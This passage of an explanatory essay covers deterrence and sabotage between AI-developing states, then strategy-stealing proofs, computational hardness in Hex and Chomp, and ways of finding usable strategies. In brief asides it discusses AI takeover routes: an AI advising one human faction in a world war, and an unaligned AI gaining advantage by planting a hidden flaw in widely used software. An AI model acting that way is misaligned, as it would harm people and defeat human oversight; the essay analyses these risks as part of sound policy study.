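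Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts a probability on each part of the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down after such a delay. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

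The remaining 75% includes cases where China stays close enough behind that no large gap opens up, perhaps by stealing American models. It also includes cases where China fails to see the threat, decides not to act, or acts without success. The figure is therefore not the chance that the United States would dominate the world.

Deterrence depends on seeing a rival's bid for a decisive advantage in time. Satellites and spies can find chips and data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms may matter as much and are harder to see. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap but capable R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. A state might attack a data centre that a rival had built for ordinary cloud computing, or miss the decisive breakthrough.

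MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that fully automated AI research is a very late trigger. An AI that can write ordinary software may also be able to do AI research, so a developer could switch it to research with little warning. MAIM also relies on threats to obtain inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out its threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. However, a cyberattack that destroys a power grid is a single, obvious act, while a developer can automate its research gradually, and no one step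 may seem serious enough to justify an attack.

Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it. MIRI points out that developers can return to a saved version of a model if somebody tampers with its training. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two series of war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress.

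Another objection comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it has little reason to give up. Let G be the value of winning, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C any loss the saboteur imposes beyond the project itself. Stopping voluntarily is worth 0, while continuing is worth

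(1 − s) × G − s × C.

Stopping is better only if C is greater than G × (1 − s)/s. If C is zero, continuing is better whenever sabotage might fail. If sabotage works 90% of the time, C must be more than a ninth of G, and if it works half the time, C must be more than G itself. When G is the value of world domination, a loss even a ninth as large is enormous. MIRI therefore expects that states would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make war more likely.

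Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage doesn't have to stop every project to be useful. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Refusing all negotiation would also give others a reason to take stronger measures. But a delay prevents a decisive advantage only if the others use the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

**Avoiding a war.** A state considering sabotage also has reason to fear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would be worse without agreed steps for escalation. Their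 reply reasonably answers the charge that their proposal causes wars, but it doesn't settle whether fear of war would restrain the state building the AI or the state that wants to sabotage it.

MIRI would put the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where other states could see it more easily. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project take a similar view of prevention in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after about a decade of careful work. The economy still roughly doubles every year. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't stop superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Kokotajlo's group thus thinks an AI could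 gain a decisive advantage but that people can prevent it.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

States would have less reason to sabotage one another's AI if nuclear weapons already protected them from domination. Hendrycks and Khoja think a superintelligence might remove that protection, for instance by designing much better missile defences. Delaney is more doubtful, because states can keep the systems that control their weapons disconnected from outside networks, beyond the reach of ordinary cyberattacks. An attacker might instead send swarms of tiny drones to jam missile launchers, but would be unlikely to disable every launcher. Even an attack that disabled 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads.

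Those 30 warheads could destroy many cities but might not prevent domination. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, whose holder would almost certainly win, from an "overwhelming" one, whose holder would also suffer almost no harm. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose some of its cities, and whether it would accept that depends on its leaders as well as its technology.

Nuclear weapons could also be used to sabotage AI development. Delaney notes that a few explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across a continent and set development back by years. A leader in AI would therefore have to neutralize a rival's arsenal while its own data centres were still vulnerable to it.

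Retaliation is a less obvious answer to threats other than open attack. A government could hardly threaten nuclear war because a rival's economy was growing too fast, especially if the two countries traded. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, and Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state would punish if the attacker were a swarm of autonomous systems with no clear operator. Nuclear weapons make a quick military victory less likely, but they don't rule out the economic and political routes that Davidson and Kokotajlo describe.

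### Intelligence without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether great intelligence would bring great power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of their knowledge and tools. AI is one more tool that people can use. An AI that outperforms everyone on tests would still need money, equipment and permission to act, and people can decide how much of each to give it.

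Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations must first learn how to use it, and they expect this to take longest where mistakes are dangerous. They also think some tasks leave little room for superhuman skill, because chance limits how well anyone can do. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests between AI and expert forecasters can test the first prediction. Neither prediction follows from a theorem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a decisive advantage unlikely, though not impossible, and think good policy can keep it unlikely.

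An intelligence recursion would avoid some of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it would take place inside one AI developer, which could adopt its own inventions long before hospitals or banks did. An AI might also gain power through people who already have it. In Katja Grace's reading group, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. The AI would then need only the trust of a few leaders, not its own army. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing about AI that people use cautiously than about AI whose users are desperate to win.

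Researchers at RAND have since questioned whether the first to build advanced AI would keep its lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is what makes the race dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that the country could withstand an attack or a setback and would not need to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

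A July 2026 report from RAND suggests that countries or companies that are slower to develop advanced AI could still pull ahead later. If AI failures spread through infrastructure, supply chains and labour markets, those best able to recover might do better than those who developed it first. This would make a lasting advantage less likely, provided that the slower developers are still free to compete. Resilience would be of little use against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which would kill everyone.

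## Why a proof that a strategy exists may not help anyone find it

To copy a rival AI, deter its owners or recover from setbacks faster than they do, people need a plan they can find in time. A strategy-stealing proof does not supply one. In Hex, for example, it shows that the first player can force a win but not where to put the first stone. Mathematicians usually call such a proof non-constructive, although the Hex proof is constructive by some definitions.

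### Three meanings of "constructive"

In constructive logic, a proof that something exists has to contain a way of producing it, and it may not assume that an arbitrary statement is either true or false. The result that the first player can win Hex meets this standard, although its proof looks suspicious because it supposes that the second player has a winning strategy and derives a contradiction. A Hex board is finite and the game has no draws, so backward induction proves directly that one of the players can force a win. Strategy stealing then shows that it isn't the second player. When members of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics discussed in 2006 whether the proof breaks the rules, hendrik (2006) pointed out in *Classical/Constructive Arithmetic* that constructive logic permits the step from "p or q" and "not q" to p. The logician Harvey Friedman (2006) confirmed in the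 same discussion that the result has a constructive proof for every finite board.

Some people ask only for a procedure that is sure to finish. Chow (2006) noted that brute-force search always finds the winning strategy in Hex, given enough time. He contrasted this with computing the rank of an elliptic curve, a problem in number theory for which he said there was no algorithm. Every finite game of perfect information meets this standard, because backward induction is sure to finish.

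A player needs a method that is fast enough to use, and the Hex proof doesn't provide one. In a mailing-list post titled *Non-constructiveness*, Bill Taylor (2003) wrote that working mathematicians regard the Hex and Chomp proofs as non-constructive, but that a logician would have to count them as constructive merely because the games are finite. The philosopher Robert Black (2003) objected to the vocabulary and said that people were really talking about "feasibility".

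Sazonov (2003) replied that feasibility is what mathematicians care about when they call a proof constructive. A string of a thousand 1s is short enough to write down, but someone who listed all binary strings in order, shortest first, would need about 2<sup>1001</sup> steps to reach it. One common rule lets mathematicians conclude that a string exists if its absence would lead to a contradiction. Sazonov had also proved that, in a version of arithmetic that takes computing time into account, this rule is constructive exactly if P = NP. That would mean every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which nobody has proved or disproved.

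### How far search gets in Hex

In Hex on a three-by-three board, the first player can win by starting in the centre and following a rule that takes a minute to learn. Two empty cells then lie between the centre and each of the player's two sides, and either cell would connect the centre to that side. Whenever the opponent takes one cell of a pair, the player takes the other.

Larger boards need many such patterns at once, and even small boards raise hard questions. On a five-by-five board, a chain needs at least five stones to cross. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) settled a 2004 conjecture by proving that the shortest winning chain the first player can guarantee there has seven.

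Researchers have used computers to take the search further. In *solving 10x10 hex*, Pawlewicz and Hayward (2013) counted how often their program had to call its solver to work out who wins after an opening move in the centre.

| Board | Approximate number of positions | Solver calls |
|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 |
| 7×7 | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 68 |
| 8×8 | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 19,554 |
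| 9×9 | 2.7 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 912,352 |
| 10×10 | 1.2 × 10<sup>43</sup> | 5,821,097,789 |
| 11×11 | 2.2 × 10<sup>52</sup> | unknown |

The program needs so few calls on small boards because it recognizes patterns like the paired cells above and skips moves that cannot help. Even so, the number of calls for a central opening grew more than six-thousandfold from the nine-by-nine board to the ten-by-ten board. The hardest nine-by-nine opening took 110 days on 24 processor threads, and the central ten-by-ten opening took 63 days. If the number of calls grew by the same factor again, the central opening on an 11-by-11 board would take the same machine about 1,100 years.

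In his slides *hex etc* (2022), Hayward reported that researchers had solved 4 of the 50 essentially different openings on the 10-by-10 board, finding that two win and two lose. He listed finding any winning first move on larger boards as an open problem, so seventy years after Nash's proof, nobody could name a winning opening on the standard 11-by-11 board. In *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025), Demer and Selinger gave an explicit winning strategy for that board, but only for a player who begins with two stones on it. In July 2026, Casco and colleagues still wrote that explicit strategies were known only for relatively small boards.

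### What PSPACE-hard means

Slow programs don't prove that a problem is hard, since someone may find a better method. Computer scientists therefore compare problems with one another.

A program can work out who wins from a Hex position using little memory, although it may run for longer than the age of the universe. It can follow one line of play to the end, note the result, and reuse the same memory for the next line. It never has to store much more than the current line, which can't have more moves than the board has cells.

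PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given any amount of time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A method is fast if its running time is limited in the same way. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that no PSPACE-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

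To prove that a problem is PSPACE-hard, one shows how to translate a problem already known to be PSPACE-hard into it. The translation has to be quick, so that a fast method for the first problem would also solve the known one quickly. Stefan Reisch did this for Hex in 1981, proving that it is PSPACE-hard to decide who wins from an arbitrary, partly filled board.

Some games of this kind are easier. In Bridg-It, two players draw lines between dots, each trying to link their own two sides, and as in Hex, there are no draws. A computer can quickly find the winner of any Bridg-It position. Demer and Selinger attribute this difference from Hex to how many separate groups one move can join, which is at most two in Bridg-It and three in Hex.

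Reisch's theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to play Hex from an empty board. Bodwin and Grossman point out that his hard positions are generally lopsided, so strategy stealing doesn't apply to them, and that a skilled player might win such a game without ever reaching one. They asked instead how hard it is to find a winning move when strategy stealing proves that one exists.

### Finding a move that must exist

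The simplest example of a strategy-stealing argument is a draw-free game in which one player may choose sides before play starts. A winning choice always exists, but the player has to solve the game to know which side to choose. The game can be arbitrarily hard to solve, even though the proof that a winning choice exists takes only one sentence.

Bodwin and Grossman found this example too general to be interesting, so they looked at games more like Chomp and Hex. The games like Chomp are poset games, which start with a collection of items, some ranked below others. On each turn, a player removes one item and everything ranked below it. A player who has nothing left to remove loses. In Chomp, the items are all the squares except the poisoned one, and the corner square diagonally opposite the poisoned one ranks below all the others.

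If some item ranks below all the others, every move removes it, so the Chomp proof shows that the first player can win. Without such an item, either player might be able to win, and Daniel Grier proved in 2013 that deciding which player can win is PSPACE-hard. Bodwin and Grossman turned his problem into theirs by adding a single item.

1. Take any poset game P. Add an item m that ranks below everything in P, and call the result P′. Strategy stealing shows that the first player can win P′.
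2. Suppose that the second player can win P. If the first player opens P′ by taking m, nothing else disappears, and the opponent has to make the first move in P. The opponent therefore loses, and taking m wins.
3. In that case no other opening wins. Any other opening removes m together with part of P, which leaves a position that some first move in P would also have left. Every first move in P loses.
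4. Suppose instead that the first player can win P. Taking m then lets the opponent move first in P, so it loses, and the winning opening must be a different one.

The move m is the winning opening in P′ exactly when the second player can win P. A fast program for finding winning openings would therefore also determine who wins any poset game, so finding them is PSPACE-hard.

A simple case shows how the translation works. Suppose no item in P ranks above or below another, so each move removes exactly one. The second player then wins if the number of items is even. With four items plus m, the first player wins by taking m, which leaves four. With five items plus m, the first player wins by taking one of the five, which also removes m and leaves four. The right opening move therefore shows whether P had an even or odd number of items. Anyone can find that move here by counting, but there is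 no known shortcut when the items are ranked in a complicated way.

### The two-board construction

For games like Hex, Bodwin and Grossman translated Reisch's problem, which asks who wins from a partly filled board with Red to move, into a new game. The new game must treat both players alike and have no draws, so that strategy stealing guarantees a win for the first player.

An obvious attempt adds two tokens, r and b, to the board. Taking r means playing as Red, and taking b means playing as Blue. Whoever gets both tokens wins immediately, so when the first player takes one, the opponent must take the other. The first player then makes the next move on the board. But on some boards, whoever moves next can win, so both tokens are winning openings and the first player's choice doesn't reveal whether Red or Blue wins when Red moves first.

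Bodwin and Grossman solved this by using two copies of the board. On each turn, a player claims a token or an empty cell on either copy. A player wins by holding any of the following:

- r and a red connection on at least one copy;
- b and a blue connection on both copies;
- both r and b.

The game can't end in a draw. If neither player holds both tokens, one holds r and the other holds b. Each full copy contains either a red connection for the holder of r or a blue connection for the holder of b. The holder of r wins if there is at least one red connection. If there is none, both copies contain blue connections, so the holder of b wins.

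Suppose Blue can win the original board even though Red moves first. The first player takes b, which forces the opponent to take r. The first player can then put a stone anywhere, since an extra stone does no harm. After that, the first player answers each of the opponent's moves with Blue's winning reply on the same copy, and wins both copies. Any other opening lets the opponent take b and do the same.

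Now suppose that Red can win the original board. If the first player takes b, the opponent takes r. The first player can then move on only one copy. The opponent ignores that copy, moves first as Red on the other and wins there. So b is a winning opening exactly when Blue can win the original board, and finding a winning opening is PSPACE-hard.

A player who is given a winning opening move may still be unable to check that it wins. Many other existence proofs concern things that are easy to check once found. For example, a circuit that turns n bits into n − 1 bits must give the same output for two different inputs, because it has twice as many possible inputs as outputs. Finding such a pair may be hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by running the circuit twice. By contrast, Bodwin and Grossman note that there is generally no short proof that an opening move wins. People who asked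 a more capable AI for the best move might therefore have to trust its answer.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern whole classes of games, and some games in those classes are easy. In one game, players claim the lines between a set of points and try to complete a group of points that are all joined to each other. All first moves are equivalent, so finding a winning one takes no effort, although a winning second move may be harder to find.

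Nobody has proved that finding a winning first move is hard in Hex or Chomp. PSPACE-hardness would be difficult to prove because Hex has only one empty board of each size, which leaves little room to encode other problems. According to Bodwin and Grossman, such a proof would show either that P = NP or that PSPACE contains problems outside NP (the class of problems whose answers are quick to check), and either result would be a breakthrough.

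They also ask whether a reasonably small circuit could play Hex perfectly. Such a circuit might exist even if finding it would take impractically long. Someone who found it by luck or long training would then have a perfect player but no practical method for making one.

The Chomp proof relies on the fact that "X or not X" is true whatever X is, where X is the statement that the smallest first bite wins. Bodwin and Grossman leave open whether any natural game has a similar proof based on a more complicated formula that is always true, though artificial examples are easy to make.

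PSPACE-hardness matters in practice because we believe that PSPACE contains problems with no fast solution, but such beliefs can be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed this hypothesis or a stronger version of it and have now lost that support, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

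The proofs of PSPACE-hardness did not depend on the hypothesis. Reisch, Grier, and Bodwin and Grossman all proved that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for others, and their translations between problems still work. A method can also take less than exponential time and still be far too slow. If a problem of size n takes 2<sup>n / log<sub>2</sub> n</sup> steps, for instance, a problem of size 1,000 takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. That is far fewer than 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, but still too many for any computer to finish.

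### Winning in theory and losing in practice

Bodwin and Grossman describe a game in which one player has a winning strategy but the other wins in practice. The setter publishes a circuit that takes a string of bits and outputs 0 or 1. The solver wins by naming a string for which the output is 1. If the solver fails, the setter wins by naming such a string. If both fail, the solver wins.

With unlimited computing power, the solver always wins, because it can name a string that produces a 1 if one exists, and if none exists, the setter can't name one either.

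The setter can win in practice by using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The setter picks a random string, applies the function and publishes a circuit that outputs 1 only for strings with the same result. The solver has to reverse the function, while the setter can name the original string. With strings of 256 bits, a solver who could only guess, at a billion billion guesses a second, would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years on average.

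This depends on the function being one-way, and nobody has proved that any function is. Even widely used functions can turn out to be weaker than people thought, as Anthropic and OpenAI reported about some internet cryptography in December 2026.

The setter wins by having made the puzzle and knowing the answer, so it doesn't need a better computer than the solver. Christiano's argument assumes that people have AI as good as any rival's, but in this game an equally good AI wouldn't let the solver win. An unaligned AI could gain the same kind of advantage from a secret it created, such as a hidden flaw in software that people use.

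In draw-free games like Hex, by contrast, Bodwin and Grossman point out that going first is better even for players with limited computing power, because an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a fast program that beat every fast opponent, the first player could steal it as in Nash's proof. Stealing it takes hardly any more computing, so the first player's program would also be fast and both players would win, which is impossible.

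The strategy-stealing argument rules out an unbeatable fast program for the second player but doesn't provide one for the first. With unlimited computing power, one player must have a winning strategy. But if both players are limited to fast programs, every program might lose to some other one, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Chomp is less forgiving, because a bad first bite can lose the game. A stolen program could still help. *stealing strategies* (2013) describes a case in which Bob wins at Chomp with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the board's size. If Alice steals the algorithm and they play on larger and larger boards, the post argues, she can beat him on all but a finite number of them.

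Suppose Alice has a program that quickly finds a winning move from every position that has one. She simulates a game in which she opens with the smallest bite and the program plays both sides from there. If she wins the simulation, she opens the real game with that bite. If her opponent wins, she opens with the opponent's first reply instead. She finds a winning opening after simulating one game, but she needs an actual program to do it.

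### When one side has more memory

Greater computing power doesn't always bring a large advantage. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average, but one who follows a pattern can lose every round.

In 1993, the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath studied such games in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. Two machines, each with a fixed number of internal states, play the same zero-sum game repeatedly. A machine's current state determines its next move, and the opponent's move helps determine the machine's next state. The machines can't make random choices during play, but their owners can choose which machines to use at random beforehand.

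Ben-Porath proved that, as the machines grow, the larger one gains almost nothing unless its number of states grows exponentially with the smaller one's. If it does, the larger machine can eventually play almost as if it knew each of its opponent's moves in advance.

In matching pennies, a machine with n states can store a random sequence of n moves and repeat it. To predict the next move, an opponent has to tell apart 2<sup>n</sup> possible sequences, which is about a million for 20 states and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

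This protects the weaker player less than it may seem to, because a machine with that many states doesn't have to be physically large. A computer with 100 bits of working memory has 2<sup>100</sup> states. An opponent who wrote down the first 100 moves could predict every later round. To stay safe, the weaker player needs a sequence too long for the opponent to record, or a fresh coin toss for every round. Tossing a coin works against an opponent of any size, and in matching pennies this strategy is also easy to find.

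## Versions of the argument that supply a strategy

Anyone can carry out the strategy of tossing a coin in matching pennies, and several other games have good strategies that are almost as simple. Many of these, like strategy stealing, use the opponent's play to the player's advantage, but the player copies or answers moves that the opponent has actually made.

### Mirroring and pairing

Chomp has a simple winning strategy when the bar is square. The first player bites off the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, along with everything above it and to its right. This leaves the bottom row and the left column, two equally long arms that meet at the poisoned square. Whenever the opponent eats squares from one arm, the first player eats the same number from the other.

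On a four-by-four bar, each arm has three squares. If the opponent eats two from the row, the first player eats two from the column, which leaves one square on each arm. The opponent takes one, the first player takes the other, and the opponent has to eat the poison.

This works only if the arms are equal. On a bar with three rows and five columns, the same first bite would leave arms of two and four squares. The opponent could eat two squares from the longer arm and then mirror the first player's moves. Strategy stealing shows that some other opening wins on this bar, but we can't use the mirror rule to find it.

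Pairing, the method that wins three-by-three Hex, works similarly. The player sorts the cells into pairs beforehand and, whenever the opponent takes one cell of a pair, takes the other. The letters below mark twelve such pairs for tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, where a player needs a full line of five.

```
K  A  H  A  L
F  B  B  I  J
C  G  .  I  C
F  G  D  D  J
L  E  H  E  K
```

Every row, column and diagonal contains both cells of one pair. A player who follows the rule gets a cell in every line, so the opponent can't fill one. If the opponent takes the centre, the player can reply anywhere. Strategy stealing shows only that the first player can avoid losing this game, whereas the pairing gives both players a strategy for doing so.

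On a Hex board with unequal sides, the player with the shorter distance to connect can win with a pairing strategy, even when moving second. *A handicap strategy for Hex* (Henderson and Hayward, 2015) credits this strategy to Shannon. For example, on a board with four rows and three columns, Red has to join the top to the bottom and Blue has to join the left to the right, so Blue has the shorter distance. The following pairs work for Blue.

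```
A   B   C
  D   E   C
    F   E   B
      F   D   A
```

In row-by-row order, each letter appears first in an upper-left triangle and again in that triangle's mirror image at the lower right. The same pattern works for any board with n rows and n − 1 columns. If r + c is at most n, the cell in row r and column c is paired with the cell in row n + 1 − c and column n − r.

Suppose Red's chain runs down from the top and reaches the line between the triangles. Blue holds the partner of every cell in Red's chain, and those partners form a blue chain from the right-hand side to a cell that touches the end of Red's chain. The two chains wall off the top-right corner. Red can cross the line only on the corner side of them, and from there it cannot reach the bottom without crossing Blue's chain or doubling back through its own.

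A board with equal sides has no such pairing, but the first player can still use one by starting with extra stones. Henderson and Hayward place (n + 1)/6 stones, rounded up, along the second row of an n-by-n board. These effectively fill the whole first row, leaving a board with one row fewer, on which Shannon's pairing wins. The method needs two stones on the standard 11-by-11 board and 17 on a 100-by-100 board. Nash's proof shows that one well-placed stone is always enough to win, but the extra stones provide a strategy that a person can follow.

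### Two networks in Bridg-It

Bridg-It, in which players draw lines between dots, needs no extra stones. On a very small board, the first player tries to connect the left side, L, to the right side, R, with two dots, P and Q, in between. The first player's possible lines are L–P, L–Q, P–Q, P–R and Q–R, and each line the opponent draws blocks one of them.

The first player draws L–P, then pairs P–R with Q–R, and P–Q with L–Q. If the first player gets P–R, the link is complete. Otherwise the first player gets Q–R, and either line of the other pair joins Q to the left side.

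In *Maker-Breaker Percolation Games I*, Day and Falgas-Ravry (2018) credit Gross with the first explicit pairing for larger boards, in 1961. They also describe a more general method by Alfred Lehman.

1. After the opening line, the first player sorts the remaining lines into two networks. Each of them, together with the opening line, connects all the dots and both sides.
2. When the opponent blocks a line, one network may fall into two pieces.
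3. The other network still connects everything, so it contains a line that joins those two pieces. The first player draws it.
4. That line now belongs to both networks, and nobody can block it. Both networks are whole again.

When no free lines remain, the networks consist only of lines the first player has drawn, and they still connect the two sides. Day and Falgas-Ravry proved that on a board with equal sides, the first player can open with any line and still win this way.

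A quick test also shows whether a board has two such networks. For every way of sorting the points into q groups, at least 2(q − 1) lines must run between different groups. Bérczi-Kovács and Frank (2025), in *How to see the forest despite the trees*, trace the test to a theorem that Tutte and Nash-Williams proved independently. On the small board, the opening L–P makes L and P count as one point, which leaves three points and four lines. With each point as its own group, the test requires 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 lines, so there are just enough.

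Lehman's method guarantees a win against any opponent, however clever, because the player doesn't have to guess what the opponent intends. But the player must know the whole board in advance and be able to answer each move before the next one.

### Copying whoever did better

Peter Duersch, Jörg Oechssler, Burkhard Schipper and a colleague had people play against computer programs in a simulated market with two firms. The people easily beat every program except one, which copied the action of whichever player had earned more in the previous round. In *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper then worked out when such a rule is safe.

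Two players repeat a symmetric game. The imitator starts with any action and then switches to the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned more in that round. The opponent is assumed to be the most dangerous possible, so she knows the rule and the imitator's first action, never makes a mistake and cares only about how far ahead she finishes.

If each player has just two actions, an imitator's opponent can gain at most one round's difference in payoffs. Suppose action x earns g more than action y when the two meet. Players who choose the same action earn the same, so the opponent can get ahead only by playing x while the imitator plays y. The imitator then copies x and never switches back, because y never beats x. The opponent's total lead therefore can't exceed g, however many rounds they play.

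In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0. An opponent who goes straight against a swerving imitator gains a lead of 3, after which the imitator goes straight for good. The opponent can then either swerve and fall behind or keep crashing. The imitator is safe from being outdone but not from a disaster that hurts both sides equally, which matters if the contest is over something both could destroy.

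With three actions, the guarantee can fail completely. In rock-paper-scissors, an imitator who has just lost with rock to paper plays paper next, while the opponent plays scissors. The imitator then copies scissors and loses to rock. The opponent wins every round this way, so after 1,000 rounds she is 1,000 wins ahead.

Duersch and colleagues proved that in finite symmetric games, the opponent can get ahead without limit exactly when there is a set of actions in which every action loses to some other action in the set. Many standard economic models, including some models of price competition and arms races, have no such set.

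Copying every move is riskier than copying only moves that did better. In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013), Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper give a game with actions A, B and C. C beats B by 10 and A by 1, and A beats B by 1. Suppose a player always copies the opponent's previous move, and the opponent cycles through A, B and C. The opponent loses 1 by playing B against A, gains 10 by playing C against B, and loses 1 by playing A against C, for a net gain of 8 every three rounds. A player who copied only moves that did better would reach C and stay there.

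Unconditional copying is safe if each action x has a fixed strength f(x), and playing x against y gains a lead of f(x) − f(y). The copier always plays the opponent's previous action. If her actions are x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub> and so on, and the copier starts with y<sub>0</sub>, her total lead after the round in which she plays x<sub>T</sub> is

(f(x<sub>0</sub>) − f(y<sub>0</sub>)) + (f(x<sub>1</sub>) − f(x<sub>0</sub>)) + ... + (f(x<sub>T</sub>) − f(x<sub>T−1</sub>)) = f(x<sub>T</sub>) − f(y<sub>0</sub>).

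Everything in between cancels, so her lead never exceeds what she could gain in a single round. Duersch and colleagues proved that unconditional copying has this guarantee only in games of this form.

*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023) extended the results to symmetric games with many players. The imitator copies the most successful player whenever that player did better than the imitator. Over the long run, nobody earns more per round than the imitator if every set of actions contains one that never earns less than the best result among the other players when everyone chooses from that set. The simplest example is the public goods game, in which players pay into a fund that benefits everybody equally. Someone who pays nothing never earns less than the others, so the imitator learns to stop paying. The fund may then end up empty, even though nobody earns more than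 the imitator.

In less symmetric games, a player's opponent may have a different role and so not be worth copying. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) considers two employees of a juice company. Alice decides how much apple juice to produce, and Bob decides how much orange juice. Each faces a rival firm in a separate but similar market, and Alice copies Bob. She is certain to do as well as he does only if the payoff from each action doesn't depend on what the rivals do. Otherwise, Alice's rival might flood her market while Bob's does not, and she would earn less than Bob even if they chose the same output forever.

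That condition excludes most competition. A weaker condition is enough if Alice can mix a best and a worst action, each with a fixed payoff, because she can then adjust her average payoff to match Bob's. Ueda also proved that in some games where plain copying can be beaten, an imitator who occasionally tries other actions can become unbeatable.

### Learning from results

A player who can't see or copy the opponent's strategy can still learn from results. In a repeated game with a fixed list of strategies, each scoring between 0 and 1 per round, the player can do this with the multiplicative weights method.

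1. Give every strategy on the list a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what every strategy on the list would have earned against the opponent's actual choice.
4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e<sup>ηg</sup>, where g is what it would have earned and η is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. Then repeat from step 2.

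With N strategies and T rounds, the player's expected average is at least that of the best single strategy on the list, minus

(ln N)/(ηT) + η/8.

The first term comes from starting with no idea which strategy is best, and the second comes from overreacting to individual rounds. With 1,000 strategies, 1,382 rounds and η = 0.2, each term is about 0.025, so the total is about 0.05.

In a zero-sum game, this brings the player's average score within 0.05 of the game's value, because by the minimax theorem at least one strategy on the list would have averaged the value or more against whatever mixture of choices the opponent made. If the game is symmetric and a tie scores 0.5, the value is 0.5 and the player averages at least 0.45. The player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent beforehand, and the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the method and adapts to it.

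The method can also prepare a player for a one-time contest. Two copies of it play each other 1,382 times in simulation, and the player records how often one copy chose each strategy. By then picking strategies with those frequencies, the player will average at least 0.4 against any opponent in the symmetric game. The guarantee is only 0.4 because the errors of both copies add up. If the player can simulate the game, this procedure produces a usable strategy where the minimax theorem only proves that one exists.

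The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the list itself can be too long to store. A million strategies need about 2,800 rounds, twice as many as a thousand. Even the counter game with a heap of 21 has about a million strategies. In Othello, just two choices in each position would give 2 to the power of 10<sup>28</sup> strategies, and no computer could store their weights. Even a player who could store them would need about 10<sup>30</sup> rounds for the same guarantee.

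Step 3 can be just as hard to carry out. If the player sees only the result of the strategy it used, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of strategies rather than to the logarithm of that number.

### Questioning a stronger player

A player who asks a stronger one for a winning move can check the answer even without a short written proof. In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing power asks a powerful prover randomly chosen questions. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. These include deciding who wins from any given Hex position.

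Shamir's method turns "some move wins" and "every reply loses" into a very large calculation made of sums and products. The judge checks the result without doing the whole calculation. For example, suppose the prover has to give the total of x + 2xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 4, but the prover claims 5.

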